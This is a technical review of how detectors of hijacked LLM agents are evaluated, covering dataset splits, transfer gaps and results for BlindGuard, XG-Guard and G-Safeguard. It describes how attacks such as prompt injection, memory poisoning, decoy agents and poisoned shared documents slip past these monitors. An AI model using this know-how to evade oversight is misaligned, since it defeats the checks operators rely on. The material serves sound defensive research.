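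*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* traced errors in supervised detectors of single agents to inputs like this. One of those detectors was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. When all the tools were new, its tool features added the same constant to every agent's total, which pushed both harmless and hijacked agents towards an alarm.

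Detectors that embed text with SentenceBERT are less affected by new tool names and replies, because SentenceBERT can embed any text. But BlindGuard's own encoder has been fitted only to embeddings from the training conversations, so its training does not determine how it should handle embeddings far from those.

Pan, Zheng and colleagues write that for detectors to transfer between graphs, the two datasets must share some common knowledge, such as similar kinds of anomaly, and must not differ too much. For instance, spammers on a social network are easy to spot because they post very often, while money launderers leave subtler traces. But researchers can't yet tell in advance which datasets are similar enough. The survey lists it as an open problem why training on some additional datasets improves detection and training on others makes it worse.

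### Why no detector can catch every unknown attack

A perfect model of normal behaviour would not solve the problem either. Under the definition by Ruff and colleagues, an observation is an anomaly if the density of normal data there, *p*⁺(*x*), is at or below a cut-off *τ*. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how someone chooses to describe the data. If a reversible function *f* converts each value *x* into a new value, the density becomes

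*p*_new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*⁺(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

where |*f*′(*x*)| is the factor by which *f* stretches the scale near *x*. Spreading points apart makes them less dense.

Suppose a detector flags any point where the density is below 0.08. Point A has a density of 0.2 and point B has a density of 0.1, so neither is flagged. If the scale is stretched fourfold around A and left unchanged around B, the density at A falls to 0.05 and A is flagged, although the data contains the same information. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can produce any ranking of the points by density. For example, replacing each value with its percentile among normal values makes every value equally common, so none counts as unusual.

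Density-based detectors can still work well in practice, partly because people choose the features using prior judgement about which differences matter. SentenceBERT embeddings, for example, place texts with similar meanings close together, which reflects a judgement that differences in meaning matter.

Measuring more attributes makes an attack less likely to fall outside a detector's features, but *No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that it also makes the detector worse at noticing an anomaly in any one attribute. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows, in a simplified model with normally distributed data, that sensitivity (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate) falls in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of attributes. Going from 4 attributes to 100 would cut sensitivity to a fifth. The best detector would use the smallest set of attributes that includes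 the anomalous one, but nobody knows in advance which attribute that is for an unknown attack.

Learning theory supports a similar conclusion. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect data from unseen classes, and identifies practical conditions under which one can. One obstacle is overlap, because no detector can separate attacks from normal cases that look identical. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can be impossible even when normal and anomalous data never overlap.

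The same paper gives a learning algorithm for cases where normal data fill a convex region that contains no anomalies. A region is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. Normal data from a group of agents may not fill such a region. For example, if planners and programmers write very different messages, normal data form two separate clusters, and an attack could lie between them.

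Whether something is unusual also depends on what it is compared with. Li, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a cat picture, which is normal among pictures of cats but anomalous among pictures of dogs. Similarly, an agent that gives medical advice is unusual among agents solving arithmetic problems but not among agents discussing symptoms.

Even a perfect measure of how unusual behaviour is wouldn't show whether it is malicious. If four of five agents wrongly believe that the fox hunter lives in New Hampshire, the one that answers England is the anomaly. Sommer and Paxson made the same distinction for networks, where unusual traffic often has a harmless cause. A detector of unusual behaviour catches an attack only if the features the detector measures are unusual compared with its reference cases.

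### Can comparing agents within a conversation solve this?

BlindGuard and XG-Guard have a good answer to part of this problem, because their reference set comes from the conversation they are checking. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* argues that normal behaviour among agents depends on context, so a detector with one fixed idea of normality suits it badly. If a new dataset changes every agent in the same way, comparing them with each other can cancel the change. In symbols, if the shared shift is *b* and the group's average is *m*, then

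(*x* + *b*) − (*m* + *b*) = *x* − *m*

In the numerical example, suppose that a new dataset lowers every agent's number by 1.5, so that normal agents have a mean of −1.5 and attacked agents a mean of 1.5. The original detector now flags 31% of normal agents and 31% of attacked agents, and its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that measures each agent's distance from the group's average isn't affected. With one attacker among eight agents, its AUROC is 0.95 on both datasets, only slightly below the original detector's 0.97 on the training dataset.

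This approach also helped with the intrusion data. Li, Qiu and colleagues process test cases in batches. At several layers of a neural network, they subtract each feature's batch average and divide by its standard deviation within the batch. They also train the network on several related datasets at once, so that it learns to rely on comparisons within each batch. On the traffic from 2014 and 2015, where the ten existing detectors were at or below chance, this method reached an AUROC of about 0.62, which is a clear improvement but still far from reliable detection.

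Training a detector to adapt to different datasets seems to matter. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested an ordinarily trained image classifier, replacing only the averages from its training data with those of each test batch. On noisy photographs with 1% anomalies, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and on medical images it stayed at 0.54. Their own method, which includes the special training, reached at least 0.84 on the photographs and 0.79 on the medical images. A detector trained on agents' conversations from a single dataset gets no practice in adapting to others, so its comparisons may also transfer less well.

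Their theoretical result helps explain which shifts between datasets normalisation can remove. It shows that a detector's average loss on new data differs from its average loss on training data by at most a constant times the difference between the two normalised distributions. Normalising gives both distributions the same average and spread, but it doesn't remove other differences in shape. The result also assumes batches large enough for their averages to be stable, whereas a conversation among eight agents supplies only eight cases.

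A shared shift in the agents' embeddings cancels less exactly in BlindGuard, which compares directions instead of subtracting an average. For example, two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding the same vector of length 2, perpendicular to both, raises their similarity to 0.8. BlindGuard may still rank such agents correctly, but the differences it relies on are much smaller. Its encoder can distort a shared shift further.

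Comparing agents within a conversation should work best when they all do the same job and a new dataset differs mainly in topic. The question-answering tests come close to this, because every agent discusses the same question.

Comparing each agent with the average of its conversation can single out the wrong agent when roles are specialised. For example, a software team might have six programmers whose numbers are all 0, a tester whose normal number is 4, and an attacker whose number is 3. The average is about 0.9, so the tester is 3.1 away from it and the attacker only 2.1. The detector would cut off the tester first. It could instead compare the tester with testers in earlier conversations, but then it would depend on past data again, and a new dataset could cause false alarms. The same problem arises when a change affects only some agents, such as when one gets a new tool.

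More attackers also weaken the comparison well before they form a majority, because they pull the average towards themselves. In the original numerical example, with eight agents, the AUROC falls from 0.95 with one attacker to 0.88 with two, 0.72 with three, 0.5 with four and 0.28 with five. Published tests usually keep attackers below half of the agents. Miao and colleagues compromise exactly three agents in their main tests. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which introduces a detector that uses the language model's internal activations, varies the compromised share from 0% to 40%.

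An attack can reach every agent at once, for instance through a poisoned document they all consult. If all eight agents then repeat the same false claim, each is close to the group's average and none stands out. Comparing each agent with that average removes the signs of the attack, just as it would remove the effect of a harmless change of subject.

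## How can an evaluation be split to show failure to transfer?

Only an experiment can show how much comparing agents within a conversation helps a detector work on a new dataset, and the result depends heavily on what the experimenter keeps out of training. The table lists six ways to split the data, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Design | New at test time | What usually stays the same |
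|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual records | Tasks, tools, attack families, source of normal data |
| Task-disjoint split | Tasks | Tools, attack families, the program that generated the data |
| Held-out attack family | One attack family | Normal data, and often the tasks and tools |
| Held-out domain | A subject area, often with its tools | The method of generating records and attacks |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One whole dataset | Kinds of attack that also occur in the other datasets |
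| One benchmark to another | Potentially tasks, tools, attacks and labelling rules | Sometimes only the general idea of an attack |

The clearest measurements of how much the split matters come from supervised detectors that check single agents or single prompts, not groups of agents.

### Random and task-disjoint splits

In a random split, most tasks, tools and attack methods in the test set also appear in training, so the evaluation is in-distribution. A task-disjoint split puts all the records of a task in either the training set or the test set, so the detector can't benefit from having seen a test task during training.

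Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared a random split with a task-disjoint one, in which no task appears in both the training and test sets. The dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. In each session, a single agent worked on one of 80 tasks, and the dataset includes 34 tools. One version of Zavrak's supervised detector, which other researchers call MCPShield, received only each tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response. Its AUROC was 0.898 with the random split and 0.640 with the task-disjoint one. Zavrak attributes the drop to different tasks using different tools, which lets the detector memorise tasks instead of learning what attacks look like.

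A version given embeddings of the arguments and responses did much better, but its AUROC still fell from 0.992 to 0.891. These figures are averages over three seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. A similar detector with the same limited features also averaged 0.640 on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.106 between seeds, so the 25.8-point figure is only a rough estimate.

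A task-disjoint split leaves other misleading cues in place. In RAS-Eval, every attacked session used the language model glm-4-flash, while the normal sessions came from eight models. Zavrak warns that a text-based detector might partly be recognising glm-4-flash's style. Neither split can reveal this, because the pattern is the same in the training and test data.

Separating tasks also matters less when they all use the same tools. Tasks within each domain of AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of single-agent records, share their tools, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found no clear drop in detection performance on unseen tasks there.

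### Why a new attack family tests only half the claim

Holding out an attack family removes examples that a supervised detector would otherwise have learned from. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this with four families of prompts designed to extract a model's hidden instructions. In each round, the detector trained on three families and was tested on the fourth. On average it caught 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms. But the normal prompts for training and testing came from a single pool, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms on other kinds of normal prompt.

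Holding out an attack family doesn't change an unsupervised detector's training. If the normal test data also stay the same, its false alarm rate can't change. Developers hope such detectors will both catch unfamiliar attacks and accept unfamiliar normal behaviour, but a split that changes only the attacks tests only the first.

*Skynet* (2026), for example, trained its detector on 4,494 normal records of agents at work, then tested it on 562 normal records from the same sources and 808 anomalies from three other benchmarks. Every test used the same normal records, so the false alarm rate was 0.89% (5 of 562) in every test and for every type of anomaly.

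The detector caught all the anomalies from two of the benchmarks and 82.7% of those from the third, ATBench. But every anomaly came from a different benchmark than the normal records, so the detector could have succeeded partly by recognising the benchmark. *Skynet* reports precautions against such shortcuts in the detectors it uses for comparison, including removing raw text and evening out graph sizes. A more direct check would be to run Skynet on normal records from the anomaly benchmarks. ATBench, for example, has 503 safe records alongside its 497 unsafe ones. If Skynet flagged most of the safe ones too, it would be detecting the benchmark rather than the attack.

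Some benchmarks contain no normal records. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 272 attack emails without the malicious instruction, keeping the rest of the content, which produced 272 matching normal emails. The rewriting could leave its own traces in the normal emails, but both classes have the same subjects and senders' purposes.

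For BlindGuard, a fuller test would train on normal CSQA conversations and then use four test sets:

- CSQA with prompt injection;
- CSQA with memory poisoning;
- MMLU with prompt injection;
- MMLU with memory poisoning.

The second test changes the attack used in the first, while the third keeps the attack but changes the normal conversations. The wording of the injected text also changes in the third test because it varies with the questions. The fourth test changes both the attack and the conversations, which matters because a ranking that holds under either change alone can reverse when they are combined.

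Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attack family. An instruction to run a hidden command can reach an agent through a tampered tool, a poisoned file, a web page or its memory. If researchers group attacks by route and hold out memory poisoning, the detector may still have seen the same harmful action in training. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sorting attacks into 12 kinds according to the actions a monitor can observe. For its held-out tests, it combines these into seven families based on a standard list of security threats.

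### Holding out a domain or a whole dataset

Holding out a domain changes the normal behaviour as well. *TrajAD* (2026) trained a supervised detector on records of single agents doing mathematics, reasoning, programming and web navigation, then tested it on agents acting in simulated physical environments. The detector detects mistakes and wasted steps, not attacks. It reached an F1 score of 83.09 on the held-out domain. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and a perfect score is 100. A version also trained on that domain scored 83.84, so detection transferred almost completely.

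Finding the exact step that went wrong transferred less well. The detector found it in 38.25% of cases, compared with 52.54% for the version trained on the domain. All the domains also used the same method to make anomalies. A program altered a step in a correct record, and a language model wrote the rest. The detector may have learned traces of that method, which would help it in any domain in the collection but not on naturally occurring errors.

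In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains a detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset in turn. Leaving out a whole dataset also keeps its formatting and its method of generating examples out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 normal and malicious prompts, merging two very similar datasets for the tests. Its supervised classifiers took as input the internal activations of a language model as it processed each prompt.

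Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled data into parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset also appears in training. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead tests on a dataset excluded from training. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leave-one-dataset-out evaluation gave 0.912, a drop of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

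Individual datasets varied much more. For the six that had official test sets, Fomin compared accuracy on the test set with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The difference was 1.2 points for safeguard (97.9% against 96.7%) but 25.4 points for jayavibhav (94.5% against 69.1%). The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

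Ordinary splits overstate performance partly because 11 of the 17 datasets in the tests contain only malicious or only normal prompts. A classifier can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from. A separate classifier using the same activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average difference in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of both classes.

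A different classifier scores each held-out dataset. If the classifiers use different scales, pooling their scores can lower the AUROC even when each one ranks its own cases well. The 8.4 points therefore may not all reflect a failure to rank cases within new datasets.

Fomin also held out whole categories of prompts, so that training on one dataset couldn't raise accuracy on a similar one. Accuracy on openly harmful requests then fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category closely resemble each other. A leave-one-dataset-out test can therefore be too easy when the training data includes a near copy of the missing dataset. But accuracy on one dataset of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when the other indirect attacks were also removed from training.

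### Reading a table of transfer results

The strongest design in the table trains a detector on one benchmark and tests it on another. A single result is hard to interpret, because a low score could mean that the detector failed to transfer or that the new benchmark is difficult for any detector. A grid of every combination of training and test data helps to distinguish these explanations. The AUROC values below are invented for illustration.

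| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The diagonal cells, from 0.95 to 0.64, are in-distribution scores, and the other six are cross-dataset scores. Transfer can be better in one direction than the other. Here, a detector trained on B scores 0.80 on A, but one trained on A scores 0.70 on B.

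Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be the score of a detector trained on dataset *i* and tested on dataset *j*. There are two ways to measure the loss:

source gap = *S*(*i*, *i*) − *S*(*i*, *j*)

target gap = *S*(*j*, *j*) − *S*(*i*, *j*)

The source gap is the detector's score on its own dataset minus its transfer score. From A to B it is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and from A to C it is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so transfer to C looks worse. The target gap is the score of a detector trained on the target dataset minus the transfer score. It is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for B and 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04 for C, so most of the drop on C comes from the difficulty of C.

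The source gap can also hide a failure. A detector trained on C scores 0.64 on C and 0.62 on A, so it seems to lose almost nothing. But a detector trained on A scores 0.95 on A, so the target gap is 0.33. The source gap minus the target gap always equals *S*(*i*, *i*) − *S*(*j*, *j*), the difference between the two in-distribution scores, which does not measure transfer.

The score *S*(*j*, *j*) comes from a within-target control, in which the researcher trains the same kind of detector on the target dataset. For an unsupervised detector, this means training on normal records from the target. The test records, and preferably their tasks, must not appear in the training data. Otherwise memorisation inflates the control's score and makes the transfer loss look larger than it is.

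*Agent-Sentry* (2026) evaluates two versions of a supervised defence for single agents, one using decision trees and the other using rules selected from labelled examples. Both were trained on records of automatically generated tasks and tested on hand-written tasks, with the same seven agents and tools. The figures below are the percentages of normal runs that the defence allowed to finish.

| Version | Source | Transfer | Within target | Source gap | Target gap |
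|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 96.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 32.0 | 4.7 |
| Rules | 89.3 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

A within-target control may score poorly only because it had too little data. For the decision trees, the target gap is only 4.7 points of a 32-point drop, which on its own suggests that the hand-written tasks were harder. But there were only 126 normal runs of these tasks across all seven agents, so the within-target version had little training data, even after *Agent-Sentry* added 10% of the source data. On banking tasks, the within-target version allowed fewer normal runs than the transferred version did (66.7% against 77.8%). The rules needed less data and reached 87.1% on the same target, so the tasks can't be very hard.

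A high score needs checking too, because the control may rely on a cue that exists only in the target dataset. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* calls a poor result a failure of transfer only if the within-target AUROC is at least 0.80, with a lower confidence bound of at least 0.70, the transfer score is near chance, and the difference between the two is statistically distinguishable from zero. It also sets conditions on precision and on alternative selections of the data. If the within-target score is too low, the paper attributes the poor result to the detector's features instead. Under these rules, not all of its detectors that scored near chance on a new benchmark counted as failures of transfer.

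### Measuring how many tools are new

Two splits with the same name can differ greatly in difficulty, partly because of the tools. Tool coverage measures this directly:

tool coverage = test calls to tools that appear in training ÷ all test calls

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* counts a tool as known if it appears in the normal training records. If 80 of the 100 tool calls in a test set go to a known search tool and the other 20 are spread over nine new tools, coverage measured by calls is 80%, although nine of the ten tools are new. Counting calls gives more weight to the tools that agents use most.

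In AgentDrift, coverage was 100% for both the ordinary split and the task-disjoint one, so even the task-disjoint split can't show how a detector handles new tools. Coverage was zero when a whole domain was held out, because no two domains share a tool. It was 7.5% for detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs.

Coverage is only a partial measure of novelty. It counts a renamed tool as new even if the tool works exactly as before, and it misses new uses of familiar tools. It also doesn't apply to tests in which agents only discuss a question, since they make no tool calls. For those tests, a researcher could report how many of the agents' roles or instructions appeared in training.

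### How often do researchers run these tests?

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents' records. Six had no cross-benchmark test or within-target control, and the other five had only a partial one. Eight of the eleven tested some kind of shift, such as new tasks or new types of anomaly, but none reported tool coverage for every split.

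The five partial tests had different weaknesses. Skynet and Praetor, another detector in the audit, both took normal and anomalous records from different sources. Trajectory Guard's external datasets had no normal records, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Agent-Sentry included a within-target control but kept the same agents and tools. LlamaFirewall applied a classifier trained on Meta's own data to AgentDojo.

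The audit was not a systematic review. It searched arXiv and Google Scholar up to September 2026 without a registered search procedure, and it acknowledges that it may have missed relevant detectors. One of the eleven evaluations only checked whether a benchmark was too easy, and another reported no numerical results. The eleven do not include BlindGuard, XG-Guard or G-Safeguard, so the counts don't directly describe research on the detectors that compare agents in a group.

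Some classifications are also debatable. TrajAD is among the six without a test, although its comparison with a version trained on the held-out domain serves much the same purpose as a within-target control. Reclassifying it would leave five without a test and six with a partial one, which hardly changes the overall pattern.

### What should a report on such a test include?

A study should give the source of its normal data separately from the source of its attacks for the training data, any data used to choose the threshold, and the test data. Otherwise, a reader can't tell which of these designs it used. Stating that a detector was "tested on three unseen benchmarks" is not enough because all the normal records may still come from the original source, as Skynet's tests show.

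The study should also describe the format of the data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that where detectors of injected instructions worked depended on the form of the training inputs, not on overlap in the attack text. Removing duplicate attacks from the test set therefore would not make it a test on new data if the inputs kept the same form. The description should include the backbone model, since replacing it can change how both normal and malicious agents write. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) designed *MAADBench*, a multi-agent benchmark, so that researchers can regenerate it with new backbones, and they released 5,200 records from five backbones.

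Researchers must also report how they chose the detector's settings. If they try several settings on the target dataset and report the best result, the target has influenced the detector even though none of its records were used in training. Fomin chose which layer of each language model to read by comparing average accuracy on the held-out datasets. This probably makes the leave-one-dataset-out scores slightly too high and the reported gaps slightly too small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main results use the final layer even though another layer was slightly more accurate, so this concern applies less to those results. A similar concern may apply to XG-Guard, which uses separate settings for different datasets.

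Finally, a study should repeat training with several seeds and give an interval for each score and each gap. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector caught about 82% of attacks with one seed but averaged 77% over three, so a single run could mislead. The intervals must also account for similar records. The AgentDojo test in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* has 2,686 records but only 117 different user tasks, so the paper calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks. Treating the records as independent would probably make the intervals too narrow.

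## What have tests on multi-agent systems found?

The best unsupervised detectors find most malicious agents in the datasets their developers chose. One test suggests that an unsupervised detector can handle an attack family that defeats a supervised one. Almost nothing is known about how these detectors would perform on a new dataset. The papers on BlindGuard, XG-Guard, SAIGuard and INFA-Guard all report results on several datasets, but none describes training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. The closest comparison comes from a study of distributed backdoors, in which a supervised detector was trained with one set of tools and tested with another.

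### The shared test bed

Most of the evidence comes from the test bed that Wang and colleagues built for G-Safeguard, and later teams kept it almost unchanged. BlindGuard and XG-Guard use its five datasets and add memory attacks on CSQA, which makes six tests. Each test runs in all four layouts, for 24 combinations. Three of the eight agents are attackers, and the agents usually run on GPT-4o-mini.

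Rui Miao and Yixin Liu co-authored the papers on BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard, so agreement between those papers is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

Miao and colleagues don't state how many conversations they tested, but it was probably 60 for each combination. Without an attack, accuracy on CSQA questions was always 88.3%, 90.0%, 91.7%, 98.3% or 100%, which corresponds to 53, 54, 55, 59 or 60 correct answers out of 60. Sixty conversations would contain 180 malicious agents.

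The published AUROC values also seem to come from the three agents that the detector flags in each conversation, not from its full ranking of all eight. Suppose that a detector catches a share *h* of the attackers. Its remaining flags fall on normal agents, so it flags a share 0.6(1 − *h*) of those. An AUROC calculated from flags alone is the average of two shares, the attackers that the detector flags and the normal agents that it leaves alone:

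AUROC = ½[*h* + 1 − 0.6(1 − *h*)] = 0.2 + 0.8*h*

With 180 attackers, each additional attacker caught raises the AUROC by 0.8/180, or 0.44 percentage points. Nearly all the published values fit this pattern, and the highest are 100, 99.56, 99.11, 98.67 and 98.22. Miao and colleagues also link their choice of three flags to how AUROC is calculated.

An AUROC based on flags can differ a lot from one based on the full ranking. Suppose a detector ranks eight agents, and the three attackers come first, second and fourth. Then 14 of the 15 attacker-normal pairs are in the right order, so the full AUROC is 0.93. But if the detector flags its top three agents, it catches two attackers and wrongly flags one normal agent, so the AUROC based on flags is 0.73. That figure would be the same if the third attacker were ranked last, but the full AUROC would fall to 0.67.

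Under this formula, an AUROC of 80 means the detector caught three quarters of the attackers. Flagging three agents at random would catch 37.5% of the attackers and give an AUROC of 50, and catching none would give 20. With only 180 attackers, an AUROC around 75 is uncertain by at least five points either way.

### The main results

The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the four layouts, rounded to whole numbers. The XG-Guard figures come from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* and the others from Miao and colleagues. G-Safeguard is the only supervised detector in the table.

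| Test | DOMINANT | PREM | TAM | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 38–47 | 51–57 | 45–57 | 75–86 | 87–91 | 99–100 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 57–63 | 43–49 | 49–64 | 84–86 | 92–95 | 99 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 68–70 | 53–70 | 46–68 | 60–76 | 97–99 | 98–99 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 85–89 | 86–94 | 52–71 | 80–94 | 99–100 | 98–100 |
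| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 64–65 | 61–62 | 50–66 | 77–89 | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 36–40 | 64–70 | 51–61 | 73–76 | 91–96 | 94–96 |

DOMINANT's results show that a single good score can be misleading. In the chain layout, it scores 88 on tool attacks but 36 on memory attacks on CSQA. With a score of 36, it caught about 37 of the 180 attackers, whereas flagging agents at random would have caught 67 or 68.

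These failures seem to depend more on the dataset than on the attack. DOMINANT scores below 50 on CSQA for both prompt injection and memory attacks, but about 65 for memory attacks on PoisonRAG. DOMINANT flags agents whose data it reconstructs poorly, so its low scores on CSQA probably mean that the attackers' replies were easier to reconstruct than the normal ones.

InjecAgent, by contrast, is easy for several methods. On this dataset, PREM matches or beats BlindGuard in all four layouts. Tool attacks often change the subject of a reply, which many kinds of detector can pick up. A high score on InjecAgent is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find subtler attacks.

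BlindGuard's AUROC ranges from 60 to 94. It varies widely between datasets even when the attack family and layout stay the same. For prompt injection in the tree layout, it is 84 on MMLU, 75 on CSQA and 60 on GSM8K. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with an AUROC above 80, but it exceeds 80 in only 11 of the 24 combinations.

One possible reason for the weak results on GSM8K is that a wrong solution to a mathematics problem may differ from a correct one in just a few numbers, which barely change an embedding of the whole reply. XG-Guard, which also examines individual tokens, scores 97 to 99 on the same problems. But its token scores account for only part of its lead. In the chain layout, XG-Guard scores 97.8 with them and 87.6 without them, while BlindGuard scores 65.3 in the same set of tests. The remaining 22 points of the lead must come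 from other differences, such as the training task or the settings that XG-Guard's developers chose for each dataset.

XG-Guard has the best results of any unsupervised detector in the table, from 87.1 to 99.6. Prompt injection on CSQA gives 87.1 in the chain and 89.8 in the tree, although *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes the results as above 90 in every setting. XG-Guard still comes close to G-Safeguard without using any attack labels.

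### Do the two sets of tests agree?

The XG-Guard paper repeated BlindGuard's tests on all 24 combinations. Its AUROC values are all within about five points of the original ones, and most are much closer. BlindGuard's detection results are therefore fairly reproducible on this test bed, at least by a team that shares members with the original one.

The attack success rates are much less consistent. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, TAM had an AUROC of 51 on CSQA memory attacks in the chain layout, barely better than flagging agents at random. Yet ASR@3 fell from 27% without a defence to 13% with TAM. Cutting off any three agents removes some of the attackers' messages, so ASR@3 can fall even if the detector can't tell which agents are attackers.

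*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* reports the opposite result on the same test. ASR@3 rose from 21% without a defence to 38% with TAM, 41% with DOMINANT and 42% with PREM. A defence can raise ASR@3 if it cuts off normal agents, because the attackers then supply a larger share of the remaining messages. But that wouldn't explain why the two papers disagree. They do agree that BlindGuard reduced ASR@3, to 7% in the first paper and 12% in the second.

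Neither paper includes a control that cuts off three random agents in each conversation. If ASR@3 fell just as much with this control, the benefit would come from having fewer messages and not from detection.

### BlindGuard's cross-attack test

In their one direct test of transfer between attack families, Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard and BlindGuard for prompt injection on CSQA and tested both against memory attacks on the same dataset. The table compares the results with those from the main tests and from untrained SentenceBERT.

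| Layout | G-Safeguard, main test | G-Safeguard, cross-attack | BlindGuard, main test | BlindGuard, cross-attack | Untrained SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.67 | 59.56 | 73.78 | 73.33 | 72.89 |
| Tree | 93.78 | 60.44 | 72.89 | 78.67 | 71.44 |
| Star | 96.44 | 64.00 | 76.44 | 75.56 | 71.56 |
| Random | 95.56 | 60.44 | 75.56 | 78.22 | 74.67 |

G-Safeguard loses 34 points on average, and goes from catching about 94% of the attackers to about half. The size of the drop implies that the version in the main test had trained on memory attacks, which makes the main test a within-target control. G-Safeguard learns to recognise memory attacks when it trains on them, but not when it trains on prompt injection.

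BlindGuard performs about as well in the cross-attack test, where it averages 76.4, as in the main test, where it averages 74.7. The difference is well within the margin of error. It beats G-Safeguard by about 15 points when neither has trained on the attack. This is good evidence that a supervised detector's advantage can disappear when the attack changes.

This result is much weaker evidence that BlindGuard's training transfers. BlindGuard never sees attacks in training, so training it "on prompt injection" can only mean using clean conversations from that part of the test bed, and the normal agents in the memory test discuss the same kind of CSQA question as the agents in those conversations.

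The untrained embeddings also average 72.6, only about four points below BlindGuard in the cross-attack test. Most of the detection performance that carries over to memory attacks therefore does not come from BlindGuard's training.

Better detection also didn't always lead to a safer group. In the random layout, BlindGuard had an AUROC of 78 and G-Safeguard had 60, but ASR@3 was 13.3% with both. In the chain, ASR@3 was 9% with BlindGuard and 19% with G-Safeguard.

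Miao and colleagues also tried two new versions of prompt injection on CSQA. In the first, the attacker gave its agents the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong answer, so that their replies would look more normal. BlindGuard's AUROC was 76 to 84, about the same as for the ordinary attack.

In the second version, one malicious agent acted as a decoy, writing something unrelated to the question so that the detector would flag it instead of the others, which argued more subtly. In the chain, star and random layouts, 17% to 19% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds with BlindGuard, compared with about 20% with G-Safeguard and 31% to 36% without a defence. Miao and colleagues argue that such decoys easily mislead supervised detectors, but a gap of one to three percentage points between the two detectors is weak evidence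 for that.

### Did a single XG-Guard model handle every attack?

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* claims that XG-Guard generalises to different layouts and attack types "using a single trained model". The results in the main table would include strong evidence of transfer across both attacks and datasets if one model had produced them all.

The training settings are inconsistent with this reading. For prompt injection on CSQA, XG-Guard used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight of 0.00001 for the negative pairs. For memory attacks on the same dataset, it used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight of 0.00005. These settings apply during training, so the two results must come from separate training runs. Each test could still have used "a single trained model" for all four layouts. But the paper describes no experiment like BlindGuard's, in which the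 developers prepare a model for one attack and test it on another.

Both of these tests use CSQA questions but have separate settings, so an operator who doesn't know which attack is coming would have no way to know which settings to use. The paper doesn't explain how the developers chose the values.

Changing the layout also seems to be a mild test on this test bed. Without its token scores, XG-Guard has an AUROC of 87.56 on GSM8K and 90.67 on InjecAgent in each of the four layouts. The connections between agents evidently made almost no difference to this version, so stable results across layouts don't suggest that the detector would be equally stable on a new dataset.

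### SAIGuard and INFA-Guard

SAIGuard, which also trains only on clean conversations, checks messages before agents act on them. *SAIGuard* reports tests on four kinds of attack, one of which alters messages as they pass between agents. The average attack success rate was 5.4% with SAIGuard, compared with 16.5% with XG-Guard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard, 20.3% with BlindGuard and 34.6% without a defence.

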